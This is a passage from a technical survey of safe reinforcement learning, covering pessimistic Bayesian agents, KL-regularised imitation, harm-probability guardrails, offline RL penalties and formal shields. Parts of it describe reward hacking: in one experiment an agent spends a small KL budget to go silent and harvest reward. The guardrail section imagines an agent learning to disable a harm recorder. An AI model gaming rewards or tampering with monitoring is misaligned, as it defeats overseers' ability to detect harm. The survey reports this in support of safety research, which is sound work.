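These figures come from an upper bound, so a real agent might need far fewer questions. The exponent reflects the number of answers needed to cover an n-dimensional space so that every new state has a near neighbour. A camera image contains millions of numbers, so the method could only work on a much shorter description that still preserves the differences in danger. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the agent with a set of recorded examples, so that the mentor doesn't have to cover the whole space. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it has to compare an enormous number of candidate policies.

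### When there is nobody to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing. At each step the agent either follows a policy it learned earlier or abstains, which always gives a reward of 0. Following the policy gives a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit. The policy is known to work for one familiar input, and rewards change at a limited rate as inputs get further from that input.

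They prove that some caution is necessary, because an agent that always acts on its first step can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar input, and only where its experience has not shown that acting is harmful. Its regret is sublinear for inputs drawn independently from any fixed distribution, but the bound again worsens exponentially with the dimension.

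This works only if doing nothing is safe, which is true for a robot in a corridor but not for a car in the fast lane. An agent that abstains also doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted. Liaw and Plaut show the consequence with an example in which every input is at distance T from the familiar one. Acting might earn 1 every time or lose about LT the first time. An agent that never acts could miss a total reward of T, and one that acts even once could lose about as much, so neither can guarantee sublinear regret.

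## Theory: agents that assume the worst about what they have not seen

A robot that has only driven along corridors cannot tell from its data whether the floor continues across the stairwell. If it maximises expected reward and believes the floor probably continues, it may drive across. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that instead plans for the worst world model it still considers plausible. They wanted it to avoid failures that its designers cannot describe in advance, so it has no list of forbidden outcomes.

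### How the pessimistic agent chooses

The agent starts with a countable set of world models. Each model ν gives probabilities for the next observation and reward, given the agent's whole history and next action. The agent assigns each model a positive prior weight w(ν), with the weights adding up to 1, and updates the weights by Bayes' theorem after each step. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and policy values are scaled to the same range.

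A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is. At each step the agent ranks the models by their current weight and takes them from the top until the weights add up to more than β. Writing M for this top set and V(π, ν) for the value of policy π in model ν, the agent follows the policy

π^β = argmax_π min_{ν ∈ M} V(π, ν),

which is the policy with the best worst case in the set.

Suppose the robot has to reach the far side of the building and has four models of what lies ahead.

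| Model | Belief | Value of driving across | Value of taking the lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The floor continues | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The floor continues, but a gate slows the robot down | 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| The floor stops at the stairs | 0.02 | 0 | 0.6 |
| The lift falls | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0 |

An agent that maximises expected value drives across, because that averages 0.87 and the lift averages 0.59. A pessimist with β = 0.95 also drives across, because the top two models cover 97% of its belief and driving across is better in both. With β = 0.98, the top set also includes the model with the drop, so the worst case of driving across falls to 0 and the robot takes the lift. With β = 0.995, the top set includes all four models, and both plans have a worst case of 0.

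In that last situation the agent defers to its mentor. It also defers when doing so might teach it a better way to act. To judge this, it keeps beliefs about the mentor's policy as well as about the world. At each step it samples one world model and one mentor policy from its beliefs and computes the value of that policy in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value plus a random positive number, the mentor chooses the action.

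Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent asking its mentor for help falls to zero, and that the value of the agent's policy eventually comes close to the mentor's or exceeds it. Plaut and colleagues count this among the guarantees that an agent could satisfy even if it were already in a trap. Protection against traps comes from a separate theorem.

### Why it respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter call their safety result the "Probably Respecting Precedent" theorem. It concerns an event E, such as the robot driving past the top step. Formally, E is a set of pairs, each made up of a history and a next action, and E happens when the agent's own history and next action form one of these pairs. Let μ be the true world, and let μ_E be a world that is identical to μ until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards.

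As long as E has not happened, μ and μ_E give the same probability to everything the agent sees, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights, which Cohen and Hutter call c_E. Cohen's earlier paper with Catt and Hutter used a similar pair of environments to prove that curiosity kills, but there the second environment gave the maximum reward after an untried action. An agent that must never miss an opportunity has to try that action to find out. A pessimistic agent ignores the possible reward because it considers only the worst case, and it avoids E because μ_E gives no reward once E happens.

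Suppose the current weight of μ_E is greater than 1 − β. The models outside the top set have a combined weight of less than 1 − β, so μ_E must be in the top set. Any policy whose next action causes E then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent prefers another policy if one has a positive worst-case value, and otherwise defers to the mentor. Either way, the agent does not cause E itself.

What could still go wrong is a run of misleading observations that lowers the weight of the true world, and the twin's weight with it, until the twin drops out of the top set. Cohen and Hutter limit this risk with a theorem about fair games. One divided by the weight of the true world behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, and the chance that such a gambler ever multiplies the starting stake by k is at most 1/k. So the weight of the true world has at most a 1/k chance of ever falling to 1/k of its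 prior value. Choosing k so that the twin stays in the top set gives the result:

P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)).

Here 1 − β is the share of belief that the agent may ignore, w(μ) is the prior weight of the true world, and c_E is the prior weight of the twin divided by w(μ). This bound covers the total risk over the agent's life, however long, unlike a bound on average regret.

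E can be the crash itself or an earlier action that leads to a doomed state, even if nobody could see that something was wrong until long afterwards. For the action to count as E, a program must be able to recognise it from the history within the time and memory limits that the designers set for the world models.

### How much pessimism is enough

Suppose w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001. For a failure chance of at most 1%, the fraction in the bound has to be at most 0.01, so 1 − β, the share of its belief that the agent can ignore, can be at most 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01, or one in ten million.

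Cohen and Hutter point out that experience can relax this limit. The mentor can choose all the actions for a while, and the agent can then use its updated beliefs as its new prior. If this raises w(μ) from 0.01 to 0.9, then 1 − β can be as large as nine in a million, 90 times the earlier limit. Further experience hardly helps, because the mentor does not cause E and so c_E stays at 0.001. Even with w(μ) close to 1, the agent may ignore only about one part in 100,000 of its belief.

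The value of c_E depends on the prior. A common theoretical prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in the shortest program that computes it. A c_E of 0.001 then corresponds to an event that adds about ten bits to the program. If the event adds 100 bits, c_E is about 10⁻³⁰, and if w(μ) is 0.01, the share the agent may ignore falls to about 10⁻³⁴. The designers can choose β without knowing what the catastrophe is, but they need some idea of how complicated it is to describe.

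### What the guarantee costs

Nobody can run this agent with a rich set of models. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm for approximating it considers every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to a planning horizon. With two possible actions, two observations, two rewards, a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps and there are about 10⁴¹⁴ sequences. They respond that practical approximations may keep the same properties, and that any progress in approximating Bayesian reasoning will help this agent too.

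The theorem also assumes that the true world is one of the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter argue that this assumption is harmless if the set contains all computable models. But the calculation is infeasible for that set, and a larger set also tends to leave less prior weight for the true one. A smaller set is easier to compute with but more likely to omit the true world. The set must also contain the twins. If the designers include only smooth models of the floor, with no sudden drops, the agent's worst case will be a gentle slope.

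The agent treats harmless and harmful novelty alike, because E can be any event. The robot avoids being the first to drive down a stairwell, but it may also avoid being the first to enter the new canteen. The remedy is for the mentor to go first. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum, so once the mentor enters the canteen and receives a normal reward, this refutes the twin that predicted zero. Another twin, in which the second visit is fatal, is not refuted until the second visit. There can be infinitely many such twins, but their weights add up to at most 1, so eventually each one's weight is too small to affect the choices of an agent with a fixed β.

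β therefore separates events by the weight of their twins, which has little to do with how dangerous the events are. A β low enough to let the robot enter room 214 for the first time may also let it try a dangerous action that takes equally long to describe. At the other extreme, Cohen and Hutter report that in earlier experiments, always assuming the worst possible outcome did agents more harm than good.

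The guarantee does not cover the mentor's actions. If the mentor drives the robot down the stairs, the theorem still holds. The guarantee therefore ensures safety only if the mentor can be trusted never to cause the catastrophe, including when the agent asks for help in an awkward position. Cohen and Hutter also give no limit on how many times the agent will ask before the probability gets small. With β at 0.9999999, that could take a very long time.

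### A mentor who flips coins

Cohen and Hutter give a small example in which even a very cautious agent does not end up copying its mentor. The agent can choose heads, for a reward of 1, or tails, for a reward of 1/2. The mentor flips a fair coin, so its average reward is 3/4. Whatever the value of β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

This follows from the guarantee that the agent's value approaches at least the mentor's. The agent's value must be about 3/4 or more at every late point, including just before it chooses tails. If it alternated between heads and tails, then with a discount factor of 0.9 its value just before each tails would be only 0.74, because the worse reward comes first and counts more. It therefore has to choose heads more often than tails.

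Cohen and Hutter argue only informally that the agent would do better than a human mentor on realistic tasks. An agent with β = 0.99 can exploit any regularity it is more than 99% sure of, and they think people very often overlook such regularities. This is plausible, but the worked example above required β = 0.9999999. An agent can be that sure of far fewer regularities, so one cautious enough for the safety theorem may have much less opportunity to improve on its mentor.

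### Imitating someone in a new situation

Twins also cause problems for a common method of keeping AI systems close to human behaviour. Developers of language models usually start from a base model trained to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to raise its reward, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large if the new policy often does things that the base model would rarely do. If the new policy always takes an action to which the base model gives probability p, that action adds ln(1/p) to the divergence.

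In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that this penalty can fail when the base model is a Bayesian imitator of a trusted person. For every model of the person, they construct another that is identical until some unprecedented event and maximises reward afterwards. Data from before the event fit both models equally well, so the imitator keeps some weight on the second. Once the event occurs, an agent can switch to maximising reward and incur only a single, fairly small KL penalty, even if the real person would never act that way. More training data hardly helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

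Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student, using the language model Mixtral as both the student and the base model. The agent earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. With a total KL budget of 20 for a 256-token conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a neutral 0.5, so the agent could collect many of these rewards quickly. With a budget of 10, the agent used almost all of it to switch to the same behaviour, but only partly succeeded. A budget of 10 lets an agent always do something the base model does once in about 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would behave like this. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it chose the base model over the budget-20 agent 89% of the time.

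A silent teacher is far from a catastrophe, and Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian imitator. Silence is also simple for reasons unrelated to reward, so the experiment does not test the claim that reward-maximising policies are simple. It does show that an agent can use a small budget early on to switch to simple behaviour that people would rarely show, and then continue that behaviour using almost no more of it.

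They propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy, which Cohen had developed earlier with Hutter and Neel Nanda. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it. Suppose three plausible models give driving across the stairwell probabilities of 0, 0.3 and 0.1, give taking the lift 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, and all give waiting 0.1. The imitator assigns 0 to driving across, 0.6 to the lift and 0.1 to waiting. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks for help. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, an action the person would never take gets probability 0, so no finite KL budget allows the agent to take it.

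The cubes of this imitator's probabilities of asking a question have a finite sum over all time, so the expected number of questions in T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3). But Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to compute the imitator. Where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to recommend approximating it with an ensemble (several separately trained models) unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important possibility.

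*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, a 2025 paper on training language models from human feedback, applies pessimism to the reward instead. Policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with the KL penalty than without it, but those trained with the paper's pessimistic reward model did better without the penalty, which had been ruling out good policies. The comparison uses win rates against human responses, which measure ordinary quality, so it doesn't show how either method behaves after an unprecedented event.

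### Bounding the probability of harm

A designer could also leave the agent's goals alone and apply pessimism only when checking its actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a guardrail that rejects an action if its probability of harm might be too high. They compare the problem to consulting a committee whose members all have theories that fit the data. One member is right, but we don't know which. The others could outvote that member, so it is safer to act on the most alarming prediction, provided that the committee leaves out theories with too little support.

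Their guardrail ranks theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of all theories ranked at or above it. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the set. As long as it does, the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is at least the true probability. When the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, using only the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and probability of harm also works once there is enough data. The proof doesn't bound how much data is enough, and an agent that learns while acting does not produce independent data.

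Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten levers that explodes if a single reward exceeds a threshold. Ten hidden yes-or-no values determine the average reward of each lever, so there are 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start. For a 99% guarantee, α has to be below about 0.00001. The test ran for 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls each. Guardrails with α close to 0 rejected almost every action, so the agents rarely died and earned little. Those with α close to 1 rejected few actions, and the agents died often. Guardrails with α in between did about as well as one that averaged the theories.

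This test was favourable in one respect, because the guardrail had a model of the hazard before the first pull. It knew the threshold, and the truth was always among its 1,024 theories. Even when a guardrail knows the true probabilities, allowing a 10% risk on every pull can raise the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls to 93%.

Twins can also disagree about what counts as harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when somebody records it. Both fit equally well while the recording works, but an agent might later learn that disabling the recorder looks like preventing harm. Bengio and colleagues show that with a small enough α, both theories stay in the set until the recording first fails. If the theory of actual harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper.

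*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a Scientist AI, a system that predicts the world without pursuing goals, as the guardrail for other AI systems. It warns that conditional probabilities become undefined when a question describes a situation with effectively zero probability, and suggests rejecting such questions.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a safety argument for the component that makes predictions. Their guardrail withholds an answer if the predicted probability of harm from releasing it is too far above that from abstaining. They bound the probability that training produces a predictor whose errors combine to cause serious harm, but they measure harm by the Bayesian posterior, not by what happens in the real world. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes due to missing data.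 For a catastrophe absent from the data, the main question is whether a finite dataset contains enough information to recognise the relevant hazards, and Bengio and colleagues say the theorem does not settle this.

### Pessimism about a fixed record

Practical versions of pessimism come from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from a fixed record without acting in the world during training. Two influential methods published in May 2020 learn a world model from the record, then discourage the policy from going where the model is unreliable.

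*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides all state-action combinations into known and unknown. A combination is known if the model's predicted probabilities are guaranteed to be within a small error of the true ones. In the modified model, every unknown combination leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a large negative reward at every step. HALT corresponds to the twin world, except that everything unknown leads there. The agent then trains entirely inside this pessimistic model.

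A policy's value in the pessimistic model is approximately a lower bound on its value in the real world, and the approximation gets worse as the error allowed in the known region grows. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, an error of 0.01% can make the bound too high by about 2, out of a possible range of 200. An error of 1% can make it too high by 198, which makes the bound almost useless.

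Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty instead. The agent trains on the reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a),

where u(s, a) is an upper limit on the model's error for action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If u really is an upper limit and λ is large enough, the value of a policy under the penalised reward is a lower bound on its real value. With rewards of at most 1 in size and a discount factor of 0.99, the theory allows λ = 99. A completely unreliable prediction, with u = 1, then costs as much as all the reward the agent could still earn after that step.

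Yu and colleagues see an advantage in the softer penalty because it lets the agent take a few risky steps and return to familiar ground, whereas HALT ends the attempt at once. That makes sense for a simulated runner crossing a gap in its data, but is less appealing for a robot at a stairwell, which may not be able to return, and where a high enough reward on the other side can outweigh a moderate penalty.

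Both papers tested their methods on simulated walking and running robots, and the scores are now mainly of historical interest. MOReL had the best result on 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset, against 5 for the best earlier method. A more lasting finding is that an agent trained without the pessimism learned to exploit the model's errors. It did well at first, but on three of the four robots its real performance could collapse after a few hundred rounds of training. With HALT, progress was nearly steady. Pessimism could not replace missing experience, though. A one-legged hopper scored 3,642 when it learned from the record of a partly trained controller and 2,354 when it learned from that of a random one. Controllers like these fall over often, so the experiments provide little evidence about learning from safe-only data.

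Neither method can compute the model's true error, which would require knowing the real world, so both use heuristics. Yu and colleagues estimate the error from the variance that the learned models predict. Kidambi and colleagues train four neural networks on the same record from different random starting points and mark a combination as unknown if any two predictions differ by more than a threshold. If all four networks wrongly predict that the floor continues across the stairwell, they agree, and the detector marks the most dangerous place in the building as known. Cohen and Hutter's agent always has a model that includes the drop, because the theory puts one there, while an ensemble has one only if training happens to produce it.

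Recent work keeps the same basic designs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general account of the field, still presents the penalty of Yu and colleagues and the pessimistic model of Kidambi and colleagues as the standard examples. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines the penalty with proximal policy optimization, a training algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small, for use on physical robots. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes the two 2020 methods by whether they cut off unknown regions or attach negative bonuses to them.

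*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the cut-off approach, ending a rollout as soon as it enters an unreliable region. The paper shows that this amounts to planning with a HALT state whose reward is 0 instead of a large negative number. A reward of 0 deters the agent only if it could expect a positive total by continuing. If every step has a negative reward, as when a delivery robot loses a point per second, ending the rollout early can look like the best option.

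The penalty approach can also be too cautious to be useful. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), Yu and colleagues' method should in theory make only safe improvements on the policy that produced the data, if its uncertainty estimates are accurate and λ is well chosen. In practice, it often fails to match an expert even when the data include the expert's decisions.

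## Formal methods: shields computed from a given model of the hazard

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent cannot predict that a new canteen is safer than a stairwell, but an engineer can supply that knowledge. In formal methods, a branch of computer science that uses mathematical proofs to show how systems behave, engineers write down which outcomes are unacceptable and how the relevant part of the world works. A program then calculates which actions could lead to one of those outcomes, and a component called a shield blocks those actions. A shield can prevent an accident that has never happened, provided the engineer's model includes that accident.

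### A game solved before the agent starts

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields from formal verification into reinforcement learning. The method starts with a safety rule written in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic. For example, an engineer can write that the water level in a tank must always stay below 100 litres.

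The method also needs an abstract model of the environment with a finite number of states. For each state and action, the model lists everything that could happen next. It doesn't need probabilities and can omit anything irrelevant to the rule, but it must include every relevant behavior of the real environment.

A program then treats the problem as a game. The agent chooses actions, an imaginary opponent chooses among the outcomes that the model allows, and the agent wins if it never breaks the rule. The program looks for the winning region, which contains every state from which the agent can keep the rule forever, whatever the opponent does. It begins with W₀, the set of all states in which no catastrophe has happened, and repeatedly calculates

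Wₖ₊₁ = { s ∈ Wₖ : for some action, every possible next state lies in Wₖ }.

Each round removes the states from which every action might leave the set. Because there are finitely many states, the procedure eventually reaches a fixed point, where a round removes nothing. The removed states are the doomed ones, assuming the worst outcomes the model allows. The shield permits an action only if every possible next state is in the final set.

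### Stopping in front of a wall

Suppose a car drives along a row of cells towards a wall. At each step it can lower its speed by one, keep it or raise it by one, and it then moves as many cells as its new speed. A state consists of the car's speed and the number of free cells ahead. The table shows how many free cells a state needs to remain in the set after each round.

| | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 | Speed 4 |
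|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Round 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Round 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Round 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

A car at speed 4 moves at least 3 cells in the next step, so round 1 removes the speed-4 states with fewer than 3 free cells. With 3 or 4 free cells, the car survives that step but is then at speed 3 with at most 1 free cell. Round 1 has already removed those speed-3 states, so round 2 removes the speed-4 states that lead to them. With 5 free cells, the car hits the wall on the third step, so round 3 removes that state. Round 4 changes nothing, so the program stops.

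A car that brakes as hard as it can from speed v covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 cells. At speed 4 it needs 6 free cells to stop, so with only 5 it cannot stop in time. The shield uses this formula to block actions that would lead to such a state. At speed 3 with 9 free cells, it lets the car keep its speed but not accelerate, because accelerating would leave the car at speed 4 with 5 free cells.

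The program needs no record of a crash to work this out, but its answer depends on the accuracy of the braking model. Suppose the brakes fail on every other step, starting with the first. From speed 4, the car then moves 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 cells before it stops, a total of 16. From speed v, it needs v² cells. A shield computed for working brakes would still let the car reach speed 4 with 6 free cells ahead, and the car would hit the wall on its second step.

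An engineer who knows about the fault can add it to the model. The opponent can then make the brakes fail, but never twice in a row, and each state also records whether they failed on the last step. The same procedure now gives a distance of 16 cells. If the opponent can make the brakes fail any number of times in a row, no distance is long enough, and the shield never lets the car move.

Alshiekh and colleagues' proof covers only environments that fit the model, so they count the game as won if the real environment does something the model excludes. After that point, the proof no longer guarantees the agent's safety.

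### What the engineer has to know

The model behind a shield can be much simpler than one an agent would need for planning. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank whose energy use depends on the water level in a way the engineer does not know and the agent has to learn. For the shield, the engineer only needs to know that each second 1 to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open for at least three seconds each time, which lets in up to 6 litres. The shield therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The game has 602 states, and the program computed the shield in less than a second.

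They also prove that such a shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation of the safety rule in some environment that fits the model.

A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or it can replace a dangerous action after the agent chooses it. In the second case, the agent may never learn to avoid the dangerous action, so the shield has to stay on after training. In one test, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. It learned faster with a shield and never crashed, while without one it was still crashing at the end of training.

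### Allowing a small risk

Many useful tasks carry some risk of an accident whatever the agent does. A robot that shares a corridor with people might collide with one of them even if it drives carefully, and a shield that excluded every such possibility would keep it on its charger. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare risks. For each action a in state s they calculate r(s, a), the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking that action. The shield permits the action if

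δ · r(s, a) ≤ the smallest r(s, b) of any available action b,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1 it may take only the safest, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing.

Jansen and colleagues tested a shield on the video game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. They recorded how ghosts moved in small mazes and used those records to estimate the probability of each move, but they wrote the definition of a capture by hand. By combining the two, the shield can predict a capture even if the recordings contain none.

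In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With four ghosts in a larger maze, agents won no games with or without the shield, although the shielded agents scored higher. The shield's 10-step lookahead was too short to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player.

Like Bengio and colleagues' guardrail, a shield limits the risk of each action but not the total risk. A robot might have to pass ten junctions, where the safest route at each carries a 1% risk of a collision and a shortcut carries 2%. A shield with δ = 0.5 permits all ten shortcuts, and taking them raises the chance of a collision from just under 10% to 18%. Jansen and colleagues warned that a series of bad but permitted choices could make a violation very likely.

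*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that no shield of this general kind can both guarantee a limit on total risk and leave alone every agent that already stays within the limit. The counterexample is equivalent to a coin toss that sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a fatal one, where the limit on the risk is 50%. An agent that takes the fatal action only after heads stays within the limit, and so does one that takes it only after tails. A shield that interferes with neither agent must permit the fatal action in both rooms, because its decision depends only on the room the agent has reached. A third agent could then take the fatal action in both rooms and exceed the limit.

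A shield can avoid this problem by making assumptions about the room the agent did not enter. If it assumes the worst, it keeps the agent within the limit, but in Heck and colleagues' experiments it was no more permissive than a shield that tolerates no avoidable risk. If it assumes the best, it blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions and no longer guarantees that the agent stays within the limit. Heck and colleagues also construct shields that maintain this guarantee while gradually becoming more permissive, although these can require a large collection of past situations.

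### Shields that learn from violations

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) replaced the hand-written model with a learned world model. In its method, latent shielding, the environment labels each step by whether the agent has broken the rule, and a classifier learns to recognise violations from the world model's internal states. Before each action, the shield generates a small number of rollouts and tries other actions if too many contain a predicted violation.

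The classifier needs examples of violations to learn from. He et al. call visits to unsafe states during training a "necessary sacrifice" unless the system can be trained beforehand. They kept the shield off at first, because an untrained classifier might label every state unsafe and stop the agent from exploring. In one task, where a car had to drive up to the edge of a cliff without going over, they turned the shield on only after 60 attempts, 50 of which used random actions.

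Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) extended the idea in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their shield generates 512 rollouts of 15 steps and uses a learned estimate of later violations to look 30 steps ahead. If fewer than 99% of the rollouts appear safe, a backup policy trained to avoid violations chooses the action. They tested the method on five Atari games, training once per game for 10 million steps.

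| Shield | Task | Violations in training without it | Violations in training with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Grid, fixed layout | 2,306 | 1,262 |
| | Grid, changing layouts | 15,309 | 14,018 |
| | Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 90 | 58 |
| | Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 158 | 92 |
| Goodall and Belardinelli | Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 |
| | Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 |
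| | Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 |
| | Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 |
| | Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 |

These totals cover all of training, so fewer violations occurred before each shield first prevented one. They show that learned shields could cut violations substantially, by 97% in Kung-Fu Master. But an agent that must never have an accident cannot use a method that still allows 58 in the most favourable test. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that there are few guarantees early in training, when the agent has to learn every component from scratch, and suggest starting with recorded or expert data.

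Their theory also requires a great deal of experience. In a small grid with four actions, each of which can lead to four cells, their formulas give about 11 million tries in each state for every action the agent regularly uses. This is for a 30-step horizon, an error of at most 0.09 and 95% confidence. That many tries is sufficient, but fewer might be enough.

He and colleagues also trained an agent whose shield could query the simulator directly. It had no violations in the grid tasks, but its world model predicted the future less accurately than the latent-shield agent's did. They suggest that the agent found unsafe states hard to represent because it had never entered one. This was a single visual comparison, and the more accurate model had also been trained to recognise violations, which might explain the difference. Still, an agent with a perfect shield collects only safe data. Its world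 model may then learn nothing about the danger, and the agent would be unprotected if the shield were switched off.

### Known outcomes with unknown probabilities

In two papers from 2026, the engineer specifies which outcomes each action can have, but not how likely they are. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities while the agent learns, and by default recomputes the shield every 1,000 attempts. Most of its shields use an interval for each probability. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses 10% and permits it.

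A robust shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data needed to prove an action safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent pick at random from all actions, including blocked ones, on 5% of its steps. They accept that this makes some violations during training unavoidable.

In one simulated task, the agent must visit checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. The final policy broke the safety rule in 99% of attempts without a shield and in about 4% with the standard adaptive shield. Robust shields were not always safer. In an aircraft task, a robust shield kept the agent on an imperfect route because its estimates for less familiar routes were more uncertain.

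The shield's horizon mattered even more in a task where the agent chose between two roads and had to stay on the one it chose for 100 steps. The final policy had a 40% chance of a violation when the horizon was 75 steps or less, and a 0% chance when it was 100 steps.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, provide a guarantee that holds from the agent's first step. They collect the data beforehand in a simulator, taking between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state. From these they calculate intervals that together contain all the true probabilities with 95% confidence, and compute a shield for the worst probabilities within the intervals. With the same 95% confidence, the total risk stays within the limit during and after training.

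Agents often exceeded the limit at small and moderate sample sizes when their shields were computed from single best estimates instead of intervals. With too few samples, though, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no robust shield could meet the limit. Each test used only 15 episodes, too few to confirm a small risk, so the assurance comes from the proof.

The shield also requires the agent to decide in advance how much risk to assign to each possible next state. In the coin-toss example, the agent can assign a risk of 100% to heads and 0% to tails, for an average of 50%. The shield then permits the fatal action only after heads. Because the agent commits to these risks in advance, the shield can permit every safe plan without letting the agent take the fatal action in both rooms.

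Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that samples alone cannot prove an outcome impossible, so an engineer must either specify which outcomes are possible or assume a minimum probability for every possible outcome. If that minimum is 1%, then by the rule of three, about 300 tries without a fall are enough to conclude that an action cannot cause one. But the assumption also rules out any accident that happens once in 1,000 tries. Collecting those 300 tries at a stairwell also requires sending the robot over the edge in a simulator that already includes the drop.

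### Who can write the model

Supporters of shields value a guarantee that doesn't depend on how fast the agent learns. Alshiekh and colleagues concede that needing a model is the main downside, but argue that it is unavoidable. If an action's danger depends on the situation, the agent needs some information about which situations are dangerous. Heaven or Hell supports this argument, since no agent can reliably make the right choice there without outside help.

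They also think building a model is worth the effort, and the part of it that matters for safety can be comparatively small. In one Pac-Man maze, Jansen and colleagues reduced the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹², partly by ignoring which dots the player had already collected. Computing the shield for their largest maze still took about six hours on a single processor.

Critics object that the hazard model is hard to build. He et al. call this one of the most time-consuming and error-prone steps in shielding, and warn that human biases can enter the model. Goodall and Belardinelli add that in many real settings, nobody knows the relevant dynamics or can represent them in a usable form. For example, an office floor plan shows walls and stairwells, but not the floor panel that a technician removed this morning. If the hazard model omits that hole, the shield treats driving over it as safe,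 as does a planner whose world model gives the fall zero probability.

Even a complete model is of little use if the agent misjudges which state it is in. In their tests on the Atari game Seaquest, Alshiekh and colleagues took the submarine's depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator, while the agent had to learn from the screen. A robot has no simulator to read from, so if its cameras miss the open panel, the shield's calculation starts from the wrong state.

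The critics' case is strongest in open environments such as streets and homes, where nobody can list everything that might happen. Fewer unexpected things can happen in a water tank or a fenced-off warehouse, and people can inspect a written model before relying on it. Wang and colleagues draw a similar contrast between physics simulators, whose assumptions can be explicit, and learned ones, which depend on their data and on how well they generalise. A brake engineer can read a car's written model and check whether it holds on ice, but can't check this by reading a network's parameters.

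An engineer can use different methods for different hazards. A floor plan is enough to build a shield against known stairwells, and a blocker trained on human decisions or a safety filter built on a learned world model might catch some of the dangers missing from the plan.

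## Simulator experiments: human overseers who block dangerous actions

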